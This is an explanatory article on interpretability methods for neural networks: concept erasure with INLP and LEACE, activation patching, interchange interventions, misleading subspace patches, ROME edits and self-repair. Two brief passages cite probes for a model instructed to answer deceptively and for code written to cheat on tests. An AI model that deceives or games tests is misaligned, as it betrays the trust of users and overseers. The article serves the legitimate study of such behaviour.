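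A further control gave the model the true value of the property and retrained the step after the removal. If accuracy recovers, losing that property is enough to explain the drop. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so in that case INLP had also removed other information the model used.

### LEACE

In the two-copy example, removing one well-chosen direction erases both copies. *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure, 2023) shows how to find such directions without training any classifiers. It uses the fact that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess if and only if the average state is the same for every value of the variable.

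One half of the proof is short. Let X be the state, Z the variable, m the overall average of X and m_z its average when Z = z. For a linear predictor b + WX and any convex loss L, Jensen's inequality gives

E[L(b + WX, z) | Z = z] ≥ L(b + Wm_z, z)

If every m_z equals m, the right-hand side is the loss from always predicting b + Wm. So for every linear predictor there is a constant prediction that does at least as well.

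LEACE makes the averages equal by applying

r(x) = x − A⁺QA(x − m)

Here A whitens the state, so that it varies equally in all directions. Q keeps only the directions in which the whitened state correlates with the variable, and A⁺ undoes the whitening. Of all linear maps (with a constant term) that equalise the averages, LEACE changes the states least in mean square. For a variable with K values, it removes at most K − 1 directions. In the two-copy example, the averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so LEACE removes the direction of the line between them, which erases both copies.

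LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left the tags partly readable. INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so their results suggest different places where BERT needs the tags. The INLP result is hard to attribute to the tags because so many dimensions were removed.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reached a similar conclusion. In two of its three cases, removing random directions hurt the model more than INLP did. This never happened with LEACE or mean projection. Mean projection, from *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), is a simpler method that removes a variable with a single projection based on class averages.

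Because LEACE removes so little, a tester can apply it at every layer, which the paper calls concept scrubbing. The tester fits an eraser for each layer in order, using states that the earlier erasures have already changed. Scrubbing part of speech from LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random projections of the same size left it at 0.69. In Pythia 12B the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, above the 2.66 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. A model that had lost only part of speech should still beat that predictor, so some of this damage is probably spoofing.

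### What linear erasure leaves behind

Neither INLP nor LEACE removes information that only a nonlinear classifier can extract. Suppose a state consists of two random bits, (a, b), and the variable is whether they differ. The average state is (0.5, 0.5) whether they differ or not, so INLP stops before its first projection and LEACE changes nothing. A tiny network can still compute the variable exactly.

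Linear erasure can leave nonlinear traces of a property, and how much they matter depends on what follows the erased state. Elazar and colleagues treat BERT's last step as a single multiplication by a matrix of word vectors, so linear erasure is the right standard there. Earlier layers are followed by nonlinear ones. When the team removed coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers did only 6 to 13 points worse than usual. The later layers had made the property readable again, either from its nonlinear traces or by recomputing it from the word.

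Nonlinear erasure is still unsolved. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) protected gender information against one type of nonlinear classifier, but other types still recovered it. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) found that some earlier methods had only appeared to succeed, because the classifiers used to check for the remaining information were hard to train. Its own test used the best score from ten nonlinear classifiers. The LEACE paper conjectures that no general method can remove a variable from every nonlinear classifier's reach without damaging the rest of the state, because a state could in principle encode the variable cryptographically.

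Total ablation removes all the information in a hidden state, including any that is encoded nonlinearly. If the model keeps its accuracy under total ablation, it doesn't need the variable in that state, however the state encodes it.

### The refit study

Jiang measured how often removing a probe's direction removes the variable, using three tasks with a running answer at every position. In parity, the answer is whether the number of 1s so far is odd. In S3, it is the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of three objects, which has six possible values. In Dyck-2, it is how deeply the current position is nested in two types of brackets, from 0 to 10. For each task, Jiang trained five kinds of four-layer network with four random seeds each: a transformer, two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2) and two older recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU).

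Jiang removed one direction from the hidden states, then trained a new probe on the changed states. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. On Dyck, removing the direction lowered the models' accuracy by close to a third, even though a new probe predicted the depth as well as before. On Parity and S3, it lowered accuracy by between 0 and 4.9%. An appendix reports much larger losses on Parity for what appears to be the same intervention (19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer), so the size of this effect is uncertain. The new probe's accuracy does not depend on it.

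Jiang then used INLP to remove up to 100 of 128 directions, and compared this with removing random subspaces of the same dimension. The table shows the share of above-chance accuracy that each model lost.

| Model | Parity: INLP / random | S3: INLP / random | Dyck-2, first 32 directions: INLP / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 94.5% / 0.1% | 96.8% / 3.9% | 82.9% / 3.8% |
| Mamba | 46.4% / 0.0% | 97.4% / 1.0% | 56.4% / 3.2% |
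| Mamba-2 | 97.2% / 0.0% | 98.1% / 2.1% | 67.2% / 1.0% |
| LSTM | 96.5% / 0.0% | 92.5% / 0.0% | 57.1% / 28.1% |
| GRU | 77.9% / 2.4% | 85.3% / 2.8% | 72.6% / 14.0% |

On Parity and S3, removing one direction had suggested that the models barely needed the variable, and INLP reversed that conclusion. The correct conclusion is known in advance for most of these tests, because the variable is the answer itself and the tests were at the last layer, where only a normalisation step and the output layer remain. The state there has to contain the answer, so removing one direction missed a real dependence, which INLP mostly detected.

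The erasure was not always complete. In seven of the ten Parity and S3 cases, at least one seed reached the limit of 100 erased directions before the probe's accuracy fell to chance. In the LSTM on Parity, a new probe still scored 85.9% after the erasure, so the model's drop in accuracy is ambiguous in the same way as in the two-copy example. The evidence is clearest for Mamba-2, which lost nearly all its accuracy and whose probes fell to chance after an average of 66 directions on Parity and 77 on S3.

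On Dyck, INLP always reached the limit, and removing 100 random directions caused a loss of between 31% and 64%. Jiang therefore compares the Dyck models after removing 32 directions, where the evidence is clear for the transformer and the state-space models but weaker for the LSTM and GRU. LEACE needs to remove at most ten directions for eleven depths, so it might have avoided the problem.

One Mamba network is an exception. On Parity, INLP reduced its probe to chance (51.4%) after removing only 23 directions, yet the model lost no accuracy. The state must still have contained parity in a form that the linear probe missed, because it was in the last layer and no later computation could have recovered the answer from elsewhere. So even when linear erasure is complete and accuracy does not change, the model may still be using the variable from that state.

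Jiang repeated the test on two small pretrained models, fine-tuned for the tasks, removing at most 256 of 768 directions. Accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. On Parity, the transformer Pythia-160M lost 71% of its above-chance accuracy and Mamba-130M lost 89%, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% when random subspaces were removed. The losses varied widely between seeds. On Dyck, Pythia lost 42% of its above-chance accuracy even when the removed subspaces were random.

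Mamba-130M also shows that a test of sufficiency can give a very different result from removing one direction. In the second-to-last layer, Jiang patched the state at the answer position from a clean run into a run on a different sequence. On Parity, this recovered 97.5% of the difference between the two runs in the clean answer's score. Yet removing a single direction there had practically no effect. The two results are compatible because patching transfers every copy of the variable, while removing one direction can leave other copies in place.

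### The right tensor and the right layer

Some single-direction results are meaningless because the probe reads a different tensor (array of numbers) from the one the intervention changes. Standard software does not prevent this, and it gives no error message in either of the following cases. A Mamba block returns its output separately from the residual stream, which does not yet include that output, so a tester who saves only the stream misses that block's contribution. In Pythia, the last hidden state returned has already gone through the final normalisation, but an intervention usually changes the state before that step.

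Rescaling can also distort the direction. Testers often standardise each number in the state before training the probe and then convert the weights back to the original scale, which gives extra weight to numbers that hardly vary. In Mamba-130M on Parity, the converted direction carried no more of the state's variation than a random one. Removing it changed little, whether or not the model used parity.

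Ties between layers are another problem. On Dyck, the probes reached 100% at two to four consecutive layers, so the choice of "best" layer was arbitrary. For the four-layer Mamba, it was layer 2 with two seeds and layer 3 with the other two. Removing the direction lowered performance by 12 to 14% at layer 2 and had no effect at layer 3, so the effect of layer choice looked like a difference between seeds. Jiang's rule is to use the earliest layer whose probe score is within half a point of the maximum.

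The layer where a variable is easiest to read can also differ from the layer where removing it hurts performance most. In Mamba-130M on Dyck, the probe worked best at layer 23, but removing its direction there reduced performance by only 0.7%. The largest drop, 46%, came from removing the probe's direction at layer 19.

### Features close to a causal direction

Removing a probe's direction sometimes changes the model's answers, and researchers want to know what in that direction caused the change. *Decodability is Not Causality* studied a direction that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B, with the model instructed to answer deceptively. Removing the whole direction changed 18.1% of the model's True/False answers.

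The study broke the state into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each state as a sum Σ fᵢdᵢ. Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ, the strength of that feature, is zero for most features on any given input. The probe's output is then roughly Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ). An obvious way to find the important features is to rank them by |w·dᵢ|, their closeness to the probe's direction. The study removed sets of 16 features, out of 16,384, chosen in different ways:

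| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% |
| Largest estimated effect on the answer (gradient) | 5.4% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| By closeness and strength together | 17.6% |
| At random | 0.8% |

The features closest to w had only about a third of the direction's effect. Closeness doesn't account for activation strength fᵢ, so a feature can point along w and almost never be active. When features were selected by both closeness and strength, 16 of them had nearly the same effect as the whole direction. The probe's weights were therefore a useful guide to what the model relies on only when combined with feature strength.

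In a sample of 800 statements, removing the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True. The model seems to have treated the missing features as evidence for "False", which is spoofing (giving the model misleading information) rather than deletion. The changed answers therefore do not show that the model lacked information about truth.

The method also depends on how well the autoencoder captures the probe's signal. For a probe that detects code written to cheat on tests, 74% of the signal lay in the part of the state that the autoencoder did not reproduce. Removing features changed about a third of the probe's predictions on the reconstructed states, but almost none on the original states.

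### The order of the steps

1. Probe. The tester fixes a rule for choosing the layer, trains the probe on the tensor that the intervention will change, and compares it with a control task suited to the likely shortcut.
2. Erase. Mean projection is the cheapest method, and LEACE is the better choice if the controls raise doubts. INLP makes sense mainly for comparison with older results.
3. Refit. The tester trains new probes on the erased states, including several nonlinear ones. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores an intervention on both completeness (how fully it removes the target) and selectivity (how little it changes other variables), because doing nothing at all is perfectly selective.
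4. Compare with random. The tester removes random subspaces of the same dimension at the same layer. If they do serious damage, the tester has to remove fewer directions.
5. Interpret. The conclusion depends on both the refit and the comparison.

If a probe retrained after the removal can still decode the variable, the size of the accuracy drop doesn't settle whether the model needs it. If no probe can decode it and accuracy falls much further than it does after removing random subspaces, the model probably needs the variable at that layer. The case is stronger if supplying the true value restores accuracy, as in amnesic probing, because that wouldn't repair damage to other information. If linear probes fail but the model keeps its accuracy, it doesn't need the linear encoding at that layer. It may still use a nonlinear encoding, or later layers may recompute the variable from the rest of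 the state.

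## Swapping in a state from another run

Patching replaces a state with one from a run on a different input, and that input determines which part of the state's content changes. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". States from a run on "The Louvre is in" change the landmark but keep the language and the type of question, while states from a run on the Italian version of the original prompt change the language and keep the landmark. A patching result therefore concerns only the difference between the two prompts.

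### Three runs and a score

In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt and gives the right answer. In the corrupted run, it processes a changed prompt that has a different answer. In the patched run, it processes one of the two prompts again, but the tester overwrites a chosen state with the value saved from the run on the other prompt.

To score the result, let m measure how strongly the model prefers the clean answer to the corrupted one. This is usually the difference between the two answers' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) scores the restoration of a component as

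recovery = (m_patched − m_corrupted) ÷ (m_clean − m_corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean preference. If m is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, recovery is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5. The model gives the clean answer again, because m is positive. But if m had been −6 in the corrupted run, a recovery of 0.5 would only raise it to −1, and the model would still give the corrupted answer. So it helps to report how often the answer changes as well as the score.

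### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

The tester can insert a state from the corrupted run into the clean run and see whether the answer changes, or insert a state from the clean run into the corrupted run and see whether the original answer returns. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first noising and the second denoising, although neither requires random noise. They use two logic gates to show that the two directions can give opposite results.

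Suppose the answer depends on a unit with two inputs, A and B. Both inputs are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The unit could be an OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, or an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both are.

| Gate | Clean run | Corrupted run | Clean run with A corrupted | Corrupted run with A restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 (nothing changes) | 1 (full recovery) |
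| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 (answer lost) | 0 (no recovery) |

The results for B are the same. A tester who only corrupts states one at a time will miss both inputs of the OR gate, and one who only restores states one at a time will miss both inputs of the AND gate.

Corrupting a state in a clean run tests whether its clean value is necessary for the answer. Restoring that value in a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to bring the answer back.

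Swapping in a corrupted state gives only limited evidence that the model needs the original, because the corrupted state can break the answer by spoofing, as the 9 did in model B. A broken answer shows that the model *uses* the state, but the tester still needs a total ablation to show that the model can't do without it.

Restoring has a different weakness, which is that a late state already contains the results of earlier steps. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompts are random words, corrupting any part of the circuit breaks the answer. Restoring recovers the answer only for the neuron, because restoring the head's output still leaves the wrong word in place of "Peace". Restoring the model's final hidden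 state would recover every answer, however the model had computed it, so we learn little from finding that such a late state is sufficient. Path patching can be more specific because it changes only what one component receives from another.

### The interaction hidden in a single component's effect

Most components in real models fall somewhere between the two gates. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out exactly how the two directions differ. Let a be the clean input, a′ the corrupted input and M the component. Y(a) and Y(a′) are the outputs of the ordinary runs. Y(a, M(a′)) is the output of the clean run with M corrupted, and Y(a′, M(a)) that of the corrupted run with M restored. Then

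NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

and adding the last two lines gives NIE = PIE + INT. The *natural indirect effect* (NIE) is the result of corrupting, the *pure indirect effect* (PIE) is the result of restoring, and INT is the interaction. (Pearl's original definition gave the name "natural indirect effect" to the quantity that the paper calls PIE.) For one input of the OR gate, NIE is 0, PIE is 1 and INT is −1. For the AND gate, NIE is 1, PIE is 0 and INT is +1.

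Researchers often treat the natural indirect effect as the effect that passes through one component. But the bypass around M in the residual stream keeps its clean value while the tester corrupts M. The measured effect therefore mixes in how much M's influence depends on what the bypass contains. If δ_M is the change in M's output between the two inputs, and δ_B the change in the bypass, then

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

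where H̄ is the average curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) of the rest of the network between the four runs. The interaction vanishes if the rest of the network is linear over that range, and it tends to be small when the two prompts are similar.

The choice of corrupted prompt can therefore change which components look important. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, the NIE and PIE rankings correlated at 0.919. When it used three different names, so that none was repeated, the correlation fell to 0.509. In GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

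With the three-name prompts, each direction missed important heads. The head with the largest PIE (2.575) is a "name mover", which copies a name to the output. Its interaction of −2.281 reduced its NIE to 0.294, so it ranked twelfth by NIE. Ranking by PIE missed most of a different group, nine heads that detect the repeated name or pass that information on. All nine were in the top 26 by NIE, but only one was by PIE. Their output has little effect unless other heads are also processing a prompt with a repeated name.

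Scores for single heads also do not add up to the effect of a group. Corrupting the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and corrupting the other 118 lowered it by 1.44, but corrupting all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit shift the output towards the correct name while the circuit is intact, but towards the wrong name once it is corrupted.

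The paper argues against correcting for the interaction by removing it and reporting only PIE, because PIE also misses some effects. It proposes measuring the interaction and reporting it as a diagnostic. For a single component, this requires only the two ordinary runs and one patched run in each direction. A large value means that no single number can describe the component's importance, because it depends on the state of the rest of the model. The value does not identify the other components involved. Finding those requires corrupting pairs and larger groups, and the number of groups quickly becomes unmanageable.

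Some standard test cases would not reveal the problem. Researchers often evaluate circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from written programs, whose correct circuits they know. In 99 of 129 such programs, the interaction was zero throughout.

### Predicting the new answer

If changing a state breaks the model's answer, we learn that the state matters, but not what it represents. An interchange intervention is a stricter form of patching. Before patching, the tester proposes which variable the state represents and predicts what the model should answer if the patch changes only that variable.

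*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network computes x + y at a particular location and then adds z. On the input (1, 2, 3) it answers 6. The tester replaces the state at that location with its value from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the new answer is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. An answer of 6 would mean that the model didn't use the state, and an answer of 15 would mean that the state also carried z from the second run. Random damage would rarely produce 12, and even more rarely produce the predicted answer for many pairs of inputs. The share of pairs on which the network gives the predicted answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

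The test is most informative when neither original run would have given the predicted answer. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) builds such cases from geography puzzles that a model must solve by inferring the pattern from examples. One prompt pairs places with the capitals of their countries, and another pairs universities with their countries' telephone codes, such as EPFL with 41. Suppose a researcher takes a component's state from a telephone-code run about the University of Tokyo and patches it into the capitals prompt. The model should answer "Tokyo" if that state represents only the country, or Japan's telephone code if it represents the finished answer.

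Even a perfect score on this test doesn't show that the model *needs* the variable, since model B would pass it too.

### The middle step of a two-hop question

Researchers have most often used this kind of swap on questions that require two facts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first work out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorised the link from Dallas to Austin.

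The team approximated the model's MLPs with a replacement network of 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced which features influenced which others on this prompt, and grouped related ones. The result suggested a chain from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. Because the replacement network only approximates the model, they tested the chain in the model itself. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model then gave other state capitals.

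In the most direct test, the team ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". Some swaps to places that are not US states also worked, but the new features had to be activated more strongly.

This shows that the model uses the middle step on this prompt, but not that the step is necessary. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the two-step route coexists with a "shortcut" from Dallas to Austin. The inhibition experiments don't show that the step is necessary either, because they set features to a negative multiple of their normal value, which goes beyond removing them and may give later layers false information. The example was also selected from the method's successes, and the team got a satisfying explanation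 for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tested the same pattern on 100 questions in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. The middle step was a US state in half of the questions and a country in the other half. An automated procedure found features for the middle step in 97 questions, and human review found them in two of the other three. Setting the features to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it. Zeroing is closer to removal than Anthropic's method, and the result covers far more prompts. But the model may still give the correct answer after its probability falls, and information about the state or country may remain outside the identified features.

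Longer chains give more mixed results. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* extended its Canadian flag test by asking for the administrative division that contains the capital, and swapping the country changed the answer to "Athens, Attica". The same kind of swap failed in an example where the answer was the code of an airport serving the capital. The model may have another route from the flag to the code, or the swap may have been too weak to change the answer at the end of a longer chain.

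Other evidence suggests that models sometimes bypass the middle step. *Layer-Order Inversion* examined questions of up to four hops by inserting hidden states into a separate prompt and checking which entities the model then named. On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, while the first middle entity became readable at the subject's token only at layer 5.6. If the model computed each step from the one before, the middle entity should become readable first, as it did on two-hop questions. Readability alone can't show how the model produced the answer, but the paper also cites earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after researchers had removed their knowledge of the first hop, so the middle step was unnecessary for those questions.

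A component may also matter for a two-hop question for reasons unrelated to the middle step, such as helping to produce any answer at all. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) controls for this with three kinds of question. The first asks only for the middle entity, the second is the full two-hop question, and the third supplies the middle entity and asks for the final answer. An attention head that passes on an *inferred* middle entity should matter for the first two but not for the third. The study also patches the head's contribution into a neutral prompt and checks whether the entity appears in the text the model then generates. In one case, the original question was in Korean and the model wrote "Australia", the correct middle entity.

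### A patch that works through a silent direction

Patching a whole state often changes more than the tester wants, so researchers also patch single directions within it. If v is a direction of length 1, patching from run A into run B along v gives

h_patched = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

The patch changes only the part of the state along the direction v. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can produce the predicted answer through a direction the model does not normally use.

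Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output. Its hidden state is h = (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. h₁ varies with the input but has no connection to the output, while h₂ is connected to the output but is always 0, so the input reaches the output only through h₃.

Suppose we patch from a run with x = +1 into a run with x = −1 along v, the direction (1, 1, 0) rescaled to length 1. The states are (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, −1). Their projections on v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, which differ by √2, so the patch adds √2 × v = (1, 1, 0) to the second state. The patched state is (0, 1, −1), and the output changes from −1 to 2 × 1 − 1 = +1.

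The patch makes the network behave as if its input were +1, but only by using the variation in h₁ to push h₂ to a value that it never takes on ordinary inputs. h₃ is still −1. Patching h₁ alone has no effect because it is disconnected, and patching h₂ alone has no effect because it is 0 in both runs. Replacing both with their values from the other run also leaves the output at −1. A tester would nevertheless conclude from the result of patching v that v represents x.

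This is another hidden pathway, like the silent unit in the example from Grant and colleagues. In realistic networks, an MLP layer has many dimensions that could contain one. The last step in each of GPT-2 small's MLPs maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions, or three quarters, have no effect on that step's output.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in indirect object identification because earlier work had described how GPT-2 small does this task. A few attention heads in layers 7 and 8 produce a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11, called name movers, use this signal to attend to the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups but contributes almost nothing to the task.

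The team used distributed alignment search to learn a direction that represented the order of the names, once in the MLP's internal activations and once in the residual stream after layer 8. They patched between prompts that differed only in this order. A reduction in logit difference of more than 100% means that, on average, the patched model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

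| What the tester patched at the last token | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

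Patching the MLP direction had nearly half the effect needed to cancel the model's preference, but patching the entire MLP had no effect. Removing the direction's disconnected part also eliminated most of its effect. The direction in the residual stream passed both tests.

Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so that direction can't reflect anything the MLP learned. They expect similar directions in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream.

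The effect was stronger for facts patched in GPT-2 XL. For example, patching a single direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but patching the whole MLP activation hardly changed its preference between Paris and Rome.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed distributed alignment search.

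Their main argument is that the test for disconnected parts also rejects genuine directions. In the copying network, h₃ is the real route, so (0, 0, 1) should pass. But part of this direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output. Removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along only that remainder has 20% of the original effect. In the example above, the output would rise from −1 to −0.6 instead of to +1.

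The calculation is right, but it depends on not rescaling the remainder to length 1. Although Wu and colleagues add that rescaling would make the loss larger, in this small network it removes the loss, and the output is +1 again. The test still can't distinguish a real direction from a misleading one here. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0) also passes after rescaling, and without rescaling it keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the real direction.

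The two groups also disagree about what the network computes. The state (x, 0) in h₁ and h₂ is the sum of a part along (1, 1) and a part along (1, −1). These contribute x and −x to the output, so the network can be described as computing x − x + x. On this view, the patch changes a real copy of x that another copy normally cancels. Wu and colleagues accept this as a legitimate description of the network. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels are arbitrary in the small example, but think it implausible that so many MLPs in a large model would contain strong signals that cancel exactly. The result with random weights supports Makelov and colleagues. The choice of description matters less for whether the answer needs the MLP, because patching the whole MLP leaves the answer intact either way.

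Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP direction changed at most 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that a logit measure can exaggerate an effect. A patch that lowers a name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing the answer. That is a fair warning, but the average logit difference here was about 3.5, so a 46.7% reduction is a substantial shift, although too small to change most answers by itself.

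The objection to the factual experiment is stronger because Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts, so a direction may represent nothing more general than "give the other run's answer". They tested the name-order directions on new names, objects and sentence templates, so this criticism doesn't apply to them.

The measurements are largely undisputed. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the best direction in the residual stream changed the answer as predicted in 70% of cases, while the best direction in the MLP did so in 4%.

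### Checks on a successful patch

The simplest check is to patch the whole component that contains the direction. If patching the direction has an effect but patching the whole component doesn't, the direction probably depends on a silent route or on signals that normally cancel. Removing the disconnected part provides supporting evidence, but the small network shows that it isn't enough alone.

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, because every update to a token position passes through it, while an MLP is easier to bypass. They also traced what happened before and after the direction they found there. The heads that signal name order wrote to it, and it closely matched the direction the name movers' attention was most sensitive to (a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions). This is much better evidence than a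 changed answer alone, because it identifies a route the model uses on ordinary runs.

The tester should also learn the direction on one set of examples, test it on another, and check that the effect is specific. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) has useful controls for specificity. A model answers chained questions about invented words, using facts given in the prompt, and writes down each intermediate entity. The study patches a written entity with activations that should lead to a different final answer. It also patches the same activations into a random position and, separately, patches in an entity that the prompt's facts don't mention. Neither control should produce the predicted answer. As a positive control, the study patches the relevant fact in the prompt. If that doesn't change the answer, a failed patch elsewhere is only weak evidence that the answer doesn't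 depend on the patched state.

A single patch may also fail because several components have to change together, as with the AND gate. Wu and colleagues could not transfer the name order through any individual attention head in layer 8 (0% success for each), but patching a direction across the heads' combined output succeeded in about 48% of cases.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Patching has a practical use in changing what a model "knows". After adding noise to the subject, causal tracing restores clean states one at a time to see which of them bring back the fact. Researchers took the layers with the highest recovery as the place where the model stores the fact, and developed a method called ROME to edit the weights there. ROME adds a simple matrix, the product of two vectors, to the output weights of one MLP layer:

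W′ = W + abᵀ

The vector b determines which activations trigger the edit, and the edit adds the vector a to the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues report a 2023 finding by Hase and colleagues that edits also succeed in layers where the edited fact is supposedly not stored. This seems to count against the idea that causal tracing identifies where a fact is stored, because edits should then work best in the layers it picks out.

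Silent directions could explain this. Makelov and colleagues show that an edit of this form has nearly the same effect as an intervention on one direction in the MLP's activations. In GPT-2 XL, the two matched closely from layer 20 to layer 35. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the intervention achieved less than a thousandth of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. The edit can therefore create a causal path through a layer that had no part in recalling the fact.

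A successful edit shows only that the edited layer *can* influence the answer, which is true of almost any layer that writes to the residual stream. Causal tracing tests sufficiency by showing which states can restore the fact when noise has been added to the subject. Neither result establishes that the model needs that layer to recall the fact, and there is no reason to expect editing and causal tracing to identify the same layers.

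## When other parts of the model make up for the loss

If a model's answer stays the same after an ablation, the model may still have used the ablated state in the ordinary run. Later components may have made up for the loss, as model B's memorised route does when the 7 disappears. This also happens in real models.

Suppose component A adds 3 to the score of the correct answer, and component B, in a later layer, adds 0. When the tester ablates A, B's contribution rises to 2, so the score falls by only 1. If the tester also holds B at its ordinary output, so that it still adds 0, the score falls by 3.

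The fall of 1 is A's *total effect*, the change in the output when everything after A recomputes. The fall of 3 is A's *direct effect*, the change when every other component keeps its value from the ordinary run. The difference between them is the compensation:

total effect = direct effect + compensation

−1 = −3 + 2

If B's contribution rose to 3, A's total effect would be zero, so A would seem to contribute nothing even though it had supplied the whole score. Whole layers can seem unnecessary in a similar way, and latent reasoning tokens can influence an answer that the model would also reach without them.

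### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured the direct and total effects of layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and tracked the logit of the model's preferred next word. To measure a layer's direct effect, they passed its output straight to the model's output step. To measure its total effect, they replaced its output with values from other prompts and let the rest of the model recompute.

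For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the layer's own contribution. One would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation removes that contribution and may also break later layers that rely on it. When the team ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the preferred word, lowered it less after the ablation. In the example above, B could make up 2 points by rising from 0 to 2 or from −2 to 0.

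At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. This Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected of causing the backup heads they saw in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks components and so favors robustness, but they did not test this.

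### Where the repair comes from

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in single attention heads and on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct word's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on it. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in the later layers of several model families, but the amount varied widely from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head raised the correct word's logit.

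Some of this repair needs no later attention head or MLP. Before the output step, the model divides the residual stream by a scale S, which is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that agrees with the other components usually shortens the stream. The new scale S′ is then smaller, which amplifies everything that remains. For a head with no attention or MLP layers after it,

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

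where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a logit of 10, a head that contributes 0.5, and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02. The logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so rescaling alone has made up 0.19 of the 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider this figure only a rough guide. Zero ablation can change the scale especially strongly, so they suggest avoiding it or holding the scale at its ordinary value.

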